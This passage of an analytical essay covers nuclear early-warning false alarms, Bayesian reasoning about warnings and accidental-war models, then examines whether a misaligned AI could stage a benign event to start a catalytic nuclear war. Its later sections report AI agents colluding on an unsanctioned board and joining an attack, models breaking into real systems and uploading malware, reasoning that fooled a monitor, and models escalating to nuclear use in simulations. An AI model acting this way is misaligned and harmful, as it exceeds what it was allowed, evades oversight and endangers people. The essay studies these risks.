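The check has limits, though. A vague notice is easy to match, and the 1988 agreement lets the launching side decide how large to make the impact area. The agreement between India and Pakistan allows several launches in one window, and Alberque and colleagues worry that this could make a combined test and surprise attack harder to recognize. Radar also can't show what is inside a nosecone, so a warhead meant to blind Russian radars could follow the path announced for a research rocket exactly until it detonated.

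Putting off a launch is sometimes safer. In March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States postponed a test of its Minuteman III missile so that nobody would misread it.

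## What the cases have in common and where they differ

These are the main cases in which warning crews or governments misread something harmless, or might have done.

| Event | Source | A third party's? | Who misread it | Political tension | Time to correction | Highest level reached | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez reports, November 1956 | A president's flight home, a downed British bomber, rumours | Partly | Western commands and governments | Very high | Hours to days | President Eisenhower | Good for most reports, very weak for the swans |
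| Moon over Greenland, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Yes, nature | A new American radar | Moderate | Unknown, probably minutes | NORAD headquarters | Good |
| U-2 over Chukotka, October 1962 | A lost American spy plane | No | Nobody, as far as is known | Extreme | Plane left after about 90 minutes, explanation came next day | Khrushchev | Good on the American side, very thin on the Soviet side |
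| Solar storm, May 1967 | Radio bursts from the Sun | Yes, nature | American officers who suspected jamming | High | Under an hour | Unknown above NORAD | Fair, partly recollection |
| Falling rocket body, October 1979 | Space debris | Unknown | A radar in Oregon | Moderate | Unknown, probably minutes | White House staff | Fair |
| Korean airliner, September 1983 | A civilian aircraft off course | Yes | Soviet air defence, which took it for a spy plane | Very high | Too late for the 269 people aboard | Ground controllers, at least | Good for the shootdown |
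| Sunlight on clouds, September 1983 | Reflected sunlight | Yes, nature | A Soviet satellite system | Very high | Probably under ten minutes | Petrov's superiors, perhaps the General Staff | Fair, mostly one man's interviews |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A research rocket | Nearly | Russian radar crews and officers | Low | About ten minutes | Warning command centre, perhaps Yeltsin | Good for the flight, weak for the response |
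| Mediterranean fireball, June 2002 | A meteor | Yes, nature | Nobody | Very high between India and Pakistan | None needed | None | Good for the explosion, but the danger is hypothetical |
| Three objects over North America, February 2023 | Probably hobby or research balloons | Yes | American and Canadian air defence | Moderate | Six days | President Biden | Fair, no wreckage |

Of the three famous cases, only the 1995 rocket fits the definition of a benign third-party event, and it fits imperfectly because the rocket was American. The U-2 belonged to one side in the crisis, and the Suez reports mixed harmless events with a real attack on a British bomber. The false alarms caused by the Moon and the Sun fit the definition better than any of these three.

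There is no good evidence that anyone proposed a nuclear launch in any of these cases. The alarms often ended because of information from a source other than the sensor that raised them, such as the solar observatories in 1967.

Alarms at tense moments did not always reach more senior officials than alarms at other times. The satellite alarm of 1983 may have gone no higher than Petrov's superiors, while the 1995 alarm, in a quiet year, may have reached the president. Chatham House compared these two, along with a NATO exercise of late 1983 called Able Archer, partly to judge how much tension matters. It argues that Soviet fear of an American attack made the 1983 warning more believable than it would have been at other times. That is plausible, but comparing the two alarms can't show it, because the sensors and officers also differed. Petrov, for instance, was on duty that night only because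 a colleague was ill. Probability theory gives a better reason to think that tension matters.

### Why the same report means more in a crisis

Two quantities determine how worried an officer should be about a report of attack. The prior probability is how likely an attack seemed before the report came in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if an attack is under way than if it is not. Bayes' rule combines them:

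posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds of an attack once the report has arrived.

Suppose a warning system would almost certainly produce a particular report in any hour when an attack began. It also produces that report by mistake in one quiet hour out of a thousand, or about nine times a year. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. Suppose also that the odds of an attack beginning in a given hour are 1 in 10 million on a calm day and 1 in 1,000 in a severe crisis. These numbers are made up, but they show the effect:

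Calm day: 1/10,000,000 × 1,000 = 1/10,000

Crisis: 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1, or even odds

An officer who receives a report of an attack on a calm day should look for a fault. During a crisis, the officer would be right to think an attack is as likely as not, even though the report and the equipment are the same.

Odds of 1 in 1,000 an hour are very high. Over 13 days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis, they would add up to about a 27 percent chance of attack. Officials do sometimes think in numbers of this general size, though. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recounts that Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, explained American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly by the possibility that the risk of Russian nuclear use might go "from 5 to 15 per cent". That increase slightly more than triples the odds, so the odds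 after any later warning would be higher by the same factor. Blinken was talking about a whole war rather than a single hour, so his figures can't be used directly in the example.

The likelihood ratio depends on the content of the report. Petrov doubted his warning because it showed only five missiles. If only one in a hundred American attacks would have begun with five missiles, and false warnings of that size were as common as in the example, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 10. The odds of an attack would then be only 1 in 100, even in the crisis.

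A few extra minutes are so valuable because a sensor that has had time to detect an attack, and detects nothing, provides evidence against one. Suppose an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not and is waiting for radar. If the radar would by now have detected 95 percent of real attacks, and it shows nothing, the officer should multiply the odds of an attack by 0.05, which makes them 1 to 20.

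NORAD's procedures included something like a prior. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) model of accidental nuclear war quotes Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning broader evidence about whether the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a bad enough crisis, the intelligence would already count as positive, so a false alarm from satellites or radars alone could produce a high-confidence assessment. Leaders would then have lost the protection of dual phenomenology when they most needed it.

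Bayes' rule partly justifies this, because an attack really is more likely in a crisis. But a rule that requires two signs out of three doesn't account for how much more likely it is. NORAD also worried that saboteurs or jamming might knock out a sensor, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a solar storm like the one in 1967 could have led to a high-confidence assessment without any sensor detecting a missile.

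Russian practice seems to shift similarly in a crisis. Satellite confirmation may matter less, and crews can send a missile attack signal on radar data alone. They may then apply stricter criteria and track the object for longer, which would reduce the danger somewhat.

### Bracken's argument about simultaneous reports

Bracken accepts that one broken chip or one flock of geese is very unlikely to start a nuclear war in peacetime. Every layer of the warning system adds checks, and he thought in the 1980s that the danger from a single failure had fallen a good deal over the previous 25 years. He worried more about several errors happening at once. Using Suez as his main example, he argues that when alarming reports arrive together, officers take the timing itself as evidence of a single hostile plan.

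A crisis makes such coincidences more likely. Forces on alert move more, sensors and intelligence posts send more reports, and commanders relax some of the checks that normally slow a response, because an alert is meant to let them act quickly. The warning system can't distinguish movements the other side makes to show resolve from accidental ones.

Each side also watches the other's reactions. In April 1978 two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently noticed, and the submarines went back to their usual positions. Bracken points out that in a crisis the dispersal might have looked like preparation for an attack. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how this could become a loop, in which a false alarm leads one side to raise its readiness, the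 other side responds, and the response seems to confirm the original alarm.

Bracken compares this loop with the European mobilizations of 1914. The comparison fits the loop better than the outcome. In 1914 governments knew their neighbours were mobilizing and chose to go to war, whereas a false alarm is exposed as false when no missiles arrive. The 1978 episode also ended with both sides stepping back.

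### How much four reports are worth

Officers are right to take simultaneous reports more seriously than single ones, because a real attack would produce many signs at once. The mistake lies in how much more seriously. If each of four reports has a likelihood ratio of 10, it is tempting to multiply them:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

This is correct only if the reports share no cause apart from a possible attack. Suppose each report would appear on 80 percent of days with an attack and 8 percent of days without one, which gives the ratio of 10. Suppose also that false reports tend to occur together. On one peaceful day in 20, something harmless, such as a war scare that makes every radar crew nervous, gives each report the same 80 percent chance of appearing. On other peaceful days the chance is only about 4 percent, so the average across all peaceful days is still 8 percent.

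All four reports then appear on about 41 percent of days with an attack (0.8⁴) and about 2 percent of days without one (0.05 × 0.8⁴, plus a tiny amount for four unrelated errors). The combined ratio is about 20, not 10,000. If the prior odds of an attack that day were 1 to 1,000, an officer who multiplied the four ratios would put the odds at 10 to 1, when they should be about 1 to 50.

The Suez reports almost certainly shared causes. In Hill's account, one journey by the Syrian president explains the aircraft over both Turkey and Syria, so the second sighting added much less evidence than an independent one would have. The invasion and Bulganin's threats had also made people quicker to report Soviet aircraft. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst deciding when to warn a leader, using signals that can be either independent or correlated. An officer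 with ten minutes to assess a set of reports may be unable to tell whether they are independent.

Coincidences also become common surprisingly fast as the number of harmless reports rises. If such reports arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of four or more in one day:

P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

At an average of 0.2 reports a day, the chance of four or more in one day is about 0.006 percent, or once in 48 years. At two a day, it is about 14 percent, or once a week. So ten times as many reports produce about 2,500 times as many days with four or more.

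The lower rate is realistic. Barrett and colleagues list 43 to 255 conferences a year between 1977 and 1983 at which American officers assessed a possible threat, or about 0.1 to 0.7 a day. The higher rate, two a day, is a guess at what might happen in a crisis. Because crisis reports often share causes, days with four or more would probably be even more common than the formula predicts.

Four reports in a day were not unusual that week, but an officer who judged them by peacetime experience would think them an extraordinary coincidence. In the earlier example, if a crisis makes false reports ten times as common, the likelihood ratio of each report falls from 1,000 to about 100, and the odds of an attack after one report are about 1 in 10 rather than even. Tension therefore makes an attack more likely but each report less informative, and officers may remember only that an attack is more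 likely.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate the yearly probability of war from the record of false alarms. Marsh (1985) made an early attempt in *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, which models the American warning system and was prompted by six false alarms between 1978 and 1980. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

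The most detailed published model of this kind is probably *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), in which Barrett and colleagues estimate how often the United States or Russia would fire because of a mistaken warning. In their model, a false alarm leads to a launch only if officers fail to resolve it, it reaches the leader, and the leader decides to fire. They use ranges for the numbers they don't know and run the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

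The main inputs in the June 2013 preprint are:

- a chance of a US–Russian crisis between 0 and 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, which corresponds to counting Cuba as the only one in 50 years
- a crisis lasting 13 to 30 days
- 43 to 255 lower-level alarms a year, and either none or two serious ones
- an average time to resolve a lower-level alarm of one to six minutes

The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when a leader must decide is

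P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

where w is the time available and y is the average time needed. If y is 3.5 minutes and Russia has 16 minutes, the best guess for an apparent attack by land-based missiles in a crisis, about 1 percent of alarms remain unresolved. For submarine missiles, the best guess for Russia's decision time is practically zero, so practically all of them do.

| When a mistaken launch is possible | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90 percent range |
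|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Only in crises | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The median in the first row means roughly one accidental war every 110 years. The range runs from one every 5,000 years to one every 14 years, so the model rules out very little.

With the average inputs, the two countries spend about 14 hours a year in crisis, because crises are rare and short. Those hours account for about half of the mean risk, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as a calm one. The same figures imply roughly a one in three chance of accidental war in each crisis. That seems high, but one crisis that passed without such a war isn't enough to rule it out.

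The weakest input is the probability that a leader who receives a serious false warning will fire. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on cases in which a leader didn't fire. After n such cases the probability density is

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

and the average is 1/(n + 2). For calm periods they count one case, the Norwegian rocket, so the model in effect assumes that the next leader in Yeltsin's position would fire one time in three. For crises they have no cases and the average is one half. These numbers reflect a lack of data rather than any evidence that leaders are so ready to fire.

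If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, the incident was less serious, but the model's assumed chance of firing rises to one half because n falls to zero for calm periods too.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They think some inputs are too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways for things to go wrong, and they advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure. Going 37 years without an accidental war is good evidence against a yearly probability above 8 percent, but not against one of 2 percent.

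The results for safety measures are more useful than the totals, because they compare one version of the model with another. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. Taking both forces off alert half the time would cut it only to 0.005. The model assumes false alarms happen at random times, so it doesn't cover someone deliberately causing one during a crisis.

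Other estimates are similar. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 percent, counting deliberate and conventional routes to war as well as accidents. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1 percent a year. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of deterrence failing between the United States and Russia, from all causes, at about 1 percent a year.

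This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates, like four reports from the same tense week, aren't independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and their decision times from Wallace and colleagues. Hellman also acknowledges in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence. A president's decisions can't be tested thousands of times the way a valve can.

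In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) describe 14 routes to nuclear war and list 60 historical incidents, but they did not calculate a probability because it would take too much guesswork. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* finds that assessments of the likelihood rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. On present evidence, around 1 percent a year is a reasonable guess for the probability of nuclear war from all causes, but that figure could easily be ten times too high for accidental war alone.

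### Do near misses show danger or safety?

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, argues that complex systems, including nuclear forces, fail in ways their designers did not foresee. He debated this with Kenneth Waltz, who believed that deterrence brought the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Sagan responded by citing accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

Bracken supports a similar view with examples from civilian life. After the 1965 blackout in the American northeast, experts said new designs had made a repeat impossible, but New York lost power again in 1977. The Moon and sunlit clouds likewise set off false alarms in warning systems that engineers had designed to reject false signals.

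In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that none came very close to nuclear war and that the people in charge were nearly always careful. On this view, a false alarm that officers dismiss shows that the safeguards work. Chatham House examined many of the same kinds of events in a 2014 report and concluded that the world had been lucky and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster.

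Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, provides some of the best evidence for Tertrais's position. He notes that false alerts typically lasted two to six minutes, and that in earlier years American crews had instructions to assume a fault in the system and look for its source. He also compares the famous alarms with the much larger number of similar events that caused no trouble. He counts 488 Soviet missile tests and space launches in 1985 alone, more than one a day, and American crews don't seem to have mistaken any of them for the start of a war.

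Those instructions are sensible because an attack is unlikely to begin with, but they help less when the detected object is real. They are also peacetime instructions, and during a crisis a crew might reasonably stop assuming that its equipment was at fault.

Counting incidents can't show how likely a false alarm is to lead to nuclear war. Even if Tertrais's 49 episodes were a fair sample, the fact that none led to war would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a chance of war as high as 6 percent in each. For the 12 technical incidents alone, the figure is 22 percent. A long list of false alarms doesn't prove danger either, since a system could have thousands of them and stop every one at the first check. The danger depends on how many checks remained in each incident and whether one cause could have defeated them all.

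Historians often can't agree on how close an incident came to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues note that in some accounts the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo made ready and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing. The incident can therefore support either Sagan or Tertrais, depending on which witness one believes.

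Tertrais is more convincing about harmless events in peacetime, since crews and commanders soon dismissed them. Sagan's argument is stronger for crises like that of 1962, when the fighters that went to meet the U-2 carried nuclear missiles because of an alert. There have been very few such crises, so the long record of success in quiet years provides little evidence about the next crisis.

*How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020), a historian's critique of nuclear alarmism, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. If so, modern warning systems have never been tested under comparable pressure.

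### Missing records and dramatic retellings

Both sides in this dispute rely on a distorted sample. NORAD stopped publishing its false alarm figures in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use numbers that were 30 years old. Far less is public about Soviet and Russian alarms, and almost nothing about Chinese, Indian or Pakistani ones. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many incidents remain unknown because the people involved wanted to avoid blame. Soviet officers in 1983, for example, had good reason not to publicize a fault in an expensive new satellite system.

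Because of secrecy, there have been more incidents than we know about. The hidden ones may be mostly minor, since an alarm that reached a president would have had more witnesses and been harder to keep secret. But governments also have the strongest reason to classify the most serious incidents.

Retelling tends to have the opposite effect, making each known incident sound more dangerous, as with the swans in the Suez story and the hotline in the U-2 story. Writers also choose the alarming cases. Hardly anyone mentions the uneventful Black Brant launch of 1999, although it is just as relevant to whether warning systems improve after mistakes.

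Participants can also play an incident down, as in the official history of Maultsby's unit. The best guard against both kinds of distortion is a record made at the time for some other purpose, such as the cable sent to ask about jets over Turkey or the countdown sheet from Andøya. There is usually no such record of what leaders thought during those minutes.

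## Whether an AI could arrange such an event

The scientists on Andøya were studying the northern lights and Captain Maultsby was trying to get home, so neither meant to frighten a warning crew. Someone who wanted a nuclear war might cause a similar event on purpose, and could choose when it happened. The planner could be a government, a terrorist group, or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

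A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party sets off between two other states. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy that the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a major nuclear exchange. No such war happened, and many strategists thought the idea was unworkable.

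### Three kinds of deception

An AI could try to mislead a nuclear-armed state in three ways. It could cause a real but harmless event by hiring or persuading people to do something that looks like an attack. It could feed false data to sensors or to the computers that process their readings. Or it could spread a false explanation of something that was going to happen anyway, such as a meteor or a scheduled rocket launch.

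Feeding in false data would mean breaking into some of the most closely guarded computers in the world. Johnson thinks this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, although he expects AI to make it easier. False data would also produce the kind of alarm that crews have been best at exposing. In November 1979 and June 1980, the displays showed missiles, but officers could check the sensors, which had detected nothing. An intruder would therefore have to deceive several independent systems consistently. Podvig notes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that Hart and Goldwater had already warned after the 1980 alarms that an adversary might insert stray data to confuse the crews.

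A real event would pass the check that exposed those alarms. If people launch a large rocket, satellites and radars can both detect it correctly, with no tampering. No one is known to have staged such an event to provoke a war.

False explanations have a longer history. In 1956 Soviet leaders encouraged rumours of their own intervention in Egypt. In 1995 a Russian news agency falsely reported that Russia had shot down a missile and took about 50 minutes to correct the report, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

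A story like this makes officers and leaders think an attack is more likely before any warning comes in. It doesn't put anything on a radar screen, and on its own it is much weaker than a false alarm. The greater danger is that it could discredit the true explanation of an alarm already under way.

### What Johnson and RAND conclude

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that catalytic war is becoming a "more accessible and plausible alternative" to acquiring a nuclear weapon. His reasons are that decision makers now receive more information than they can check, command systems are more automated, and AI has made convincing fakes easy to make. Cyber operations are also hard to trace quickly. A third party could therefore attack two states at once and convince each that the other was responsible, which he calls a double-sided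 catalytic attack.

Johnson illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios. In one, somebody floods social media with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The rival state can't tell whether the images are genuine, and strikes first. In another, a government hires hackers to plant a fake video of enemy commanders plotting an attack. In a third, each victim of a cyber operation blames the other. All three scenarios depend on false information rather than a real harmless event, and in each, people use the AI as a tool.

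Johnson's account of how a falsehood might spread is convincing, but in each of his scenarios leaders go from a mistaken belief to a pre-emptive strike with little in between. The historical record is most reassuring about that step. Johnson acknowledges that software might expose the fake in time, or that the two governments might reassure each other privately. His best real example, the Indian–Pakistani crisis of 2019, combined terrorist attacks, disputed territory, growing arsenals and nuclear threats on social media, but ended without nuclear use.

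RAND, an American research organization, studied AI as the instigator in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes its three routes to nuclear use:

- a government deliberately puts AI into the chain of nuclear decisions
- an AI deceives people into using nuclear weapons
- an AI gains control of the weapons without authorization

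RAND divides the deception into "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, and "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data. A staged harmless event falls between the two, because its signals are genuine but the reason for the event is not what it seems.

The researchers found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, he writes, the war would be cataclysmic, but the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. His team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their conclusion is mostly about the effects of the weapons, and it doesn't show that an AI couldn't start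 a nuclear war.

An AI could start a nuclear war by three separate routes: people could give it decision-making powers, it could deceive them, or it could gain access to the systems controlling the weapons. The Sociable treats all three as requirements, which makes such a war sound harder to start than RAND's list implies. An AI that deceived a government from outside would need neither decision-making powers nor access to those systems.

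### Six conditions

A staged event would lead to nuclear war only if six conditions held together.

The AI would need an aim that a nuclear war would serve. Such an aim is less likely because a nuclear war would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres it depends on. RAND lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause extinction, and current systems can't do that. An AI might still try if it were indifferent to its own survival or were working for a person who wanted a war.

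An AI would need to act through people or firms. Some of them might not know what they were helping with, but they would have colleagues, insurers and regulators who ask what a project is for.

The event would have to resemble an attack, and most events that are easy to arrange do not. Hobby balloons are cheap, but nobody at NORAD took them for missiles. The Black Brant rocket did look like a missile, but launching it took a rocket range and scientists from two countries. The Moon and the Sun, which nobody can control, also set off missile warnings.

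For a staged event to work, the true explanation would have to reach decision-makers too late or not at all, despite launch notices, hotlines and other sensors. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch doesn't seem to have helped the Russian radar crews, but the alarm still ended after about ten minutes.

A severe crisis would have to be under way, since a single ambiguous track in a quiet year is very unlikely to persuade anyone that a war has begun. Leaders would also have to fire before anyone found the mistake, and there is no known case of that happening.

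The probability that all six hold is

P = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × …

where each A is one of the conditions and the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance that a condition holds if all the earlier ones do. The numbers below are invented, apart from the two for a crisis.

| Condition | The AI acts at a random moment | The AI waits up to ten years for a crisis |
|---|---|---|
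| It has a motive and tries | 1% | 1% |
| It finds people or firms to carry out the plan | 20% | 20% |
| The event resembles an attack | 20% | 20% |
| The true explanation fails | 30% | 30% |
| A severe crisis is under way | 0.16% | 24% |
| Leaders fire before anyone finds the error | 2% | 2% |
| All six | About 1 in 260 million | About 1 in 1.7 million |

The crisis figures follow from Barrett and colleagues' average inputs, which give about 14 hours of crisis a year, or 0.16 percent of the time, and a new crisis about once every 37 years. An AI that could wait ten years would have about a 24 percent chance of seeing one. In this example, waiting makes the plan about 150 times as likely to succeed, a larger increase than any other single choice could produce.

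If the AI waited for a crisis, the people it needed might also refuse or delay, because governments become more careful about launches when tension is high. The United States postponed a missile test in March 2022 for that reason.

### Trying again

A planner that failed could make another attempt. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

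1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the example, a single attempt during a crisis has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of succeeding, leaving aside whether the AI would have a motive to try. Ten attempts would raise the chance to about 1 in 420.

But the attempts would not be independent, because crews learn. Suppose each failure halves the chance that the next attempt will work. The total can then never exceed

p (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2p

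or about 1 in 2,100, however many times the AI tries.

The false alarms of June 1980 suggest that crews learn, but unevenly. The alarm of 3 June lasted more than half an hour. When the same fault returned three days later, officers ended their conference after four minutes. But Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to start their engines, and it kept its own alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended. Podvig finds the second engine start hard to excuse because everybody knew by then that the system was producing errors.

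### How far to trust a small number

A long chain of conditions can make almost anything look impossible. The totals in the table depend heavily on guesses, so they are not estimates. If the last condition is given the 50 percent chance that Barrett and colleagues assumed for a crisis, instead of 2 percent, the second total rises from 1 in 1.7 million to about 1 in 70,000.

The conditions may also share a cause. If three of them each have a one in five chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in 125. If all three depend on the same thing, such as how good the AI is at planning and persuasion, that chance could be as high as one in five. Multiplying the best guesses for each condition could therefore give too low an estimate when it is unclear how capable future systems will be.

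The main reason for concern is that the planner would have to do little that is illegal or conspicuous. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials that governments watch closely, while getting other people to use theirs requires only influencing a decision. Research launches are lawful, and spreading a rumour often is too. Investigators might find honest scientists doing ordinary work, with no crime that would lead them to look further. This would matter most if a war started, because neither side would have much time to ask who had arranged the event.

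However, the planner would have very little control over what happened next. It could perhaps produce an alarm, but it could not choose which officer was on duty, how sceptical that officer was or what the leaders believed that week. Warning crews and governments have misread harmless events many times, and no launch is known to have resulted. A failed attempt would also leave behind contracts, messages and witnesses, and a second odd event in the same crisis would make people ask who was responsible. An AI with the patience and skill to meet all six conditions would probably have easier ways to do great harm.

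A plan to cause a scare would be much more likely to work than a plan to cause a war, because it doesn't require a leader to launch nuclear weapons. Governments are likely to face many attempts to cause a scare before they face a serious attempt at catalytic war, if they ever do.

### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Two investigations from 2026 give some idea of what AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, will do when their instructions don't quite fit their surroundings. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators thought the agents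 were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days in total, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

The episode is relevant because a plan with many parts would be easier for many agents than for one. It is also a reason to doubt that developers would notice such cooperation at once. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not find that they had any larger purpose. They also acted only on computers.

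The other investigation is more relevant to accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic identified two faults in their behaviour. The first was biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and the second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

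In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack.

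This suggests a way for an AI to cause a dangerous event without any hostile aim. In November 1979 people mistook a simulated attack for a real one. An AI helping to run a research project or a military exercise might make the opposite mistake and do something real, believing it was a rehearsal. A reckless AI might know that the project was real but care so much about finishing on time that it failed to check that other governments had been warned. Such an accident doesn't require a motive, which seems to be the hardest condition to meet. But it would happen at a random time, so it would probably come in a year when international tensions were low.

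Anthropic's evidence supports this only by analogy. Each incident involved a single model working on an assigned exercise in breaking into computers, without the safeguards that ordinary users' versions have. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide what the model had done. In a later reconstruction of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate for two newer models was lower but still high, at about 30 percent.

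The two investigations show that capable agents sometimes cooperate without permission and sometimes misjudge what is real, but how often they would do so outside tests, with the usual safeguards in place, is unknown. Neither investigation found an AI that was trying to cause a war, or one that had persuaded people to stage anything in the physical world.

### AI inside the warning centre

AI could also help crews decide what a signal means. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognize patterns faster than people, and could therefore give leaders more time to decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, sets out the optimists' view that better analysis would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Optimists might have in mind a case like the Norwegian rocket, where a program given the letter from Oslo could have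 compared the radar track with the announced impact areas within seconds.

There has never been a nuclear missile attack for an AI to learn from. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, makes this point about training AI to fight nuclear wars, and it also applies to warning systems. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks and past false alarms. The system might then handle the Moon correctly but misjudge a harmless event that nobody had anticipated.

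Podvig's main lesson from June 1980 is that keeping a human in the loop guarantees nothing. At one point on 3 June, a Pentagon display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers could have dismissed it for that reason alone, but about ten minutes later they raised the alarm to a threat assessment conference. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of a few numbers. The crew could have called NORAD, but that wouldn't have helped much if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

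Anthropic tested an automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A fluent explanation might also mislead an officer who has only five minutes to check it.

Podvig doubts that AI is the decisive change. He thinks the design of the command system and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more. Officers trained to expect an attack at any minute will tend to see one, whatever software they use.

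There is some evidence that military training reduces automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to it than members of the public. The result is encouraging, but it may not hold for officers who think that missiles may be minutes away. The study also notes that some of the danger comes from senior commanders' choices about how to use AI, which better-trained operators can't correct.

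### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models would recommend if a government did consult them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

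Payne's program also occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed that the change was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. The opponent could not distinguish them from deliberate escalation, which is much the same problem a warning crew faces with an unexplained rocket. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and two of those wars began when an accident raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale.

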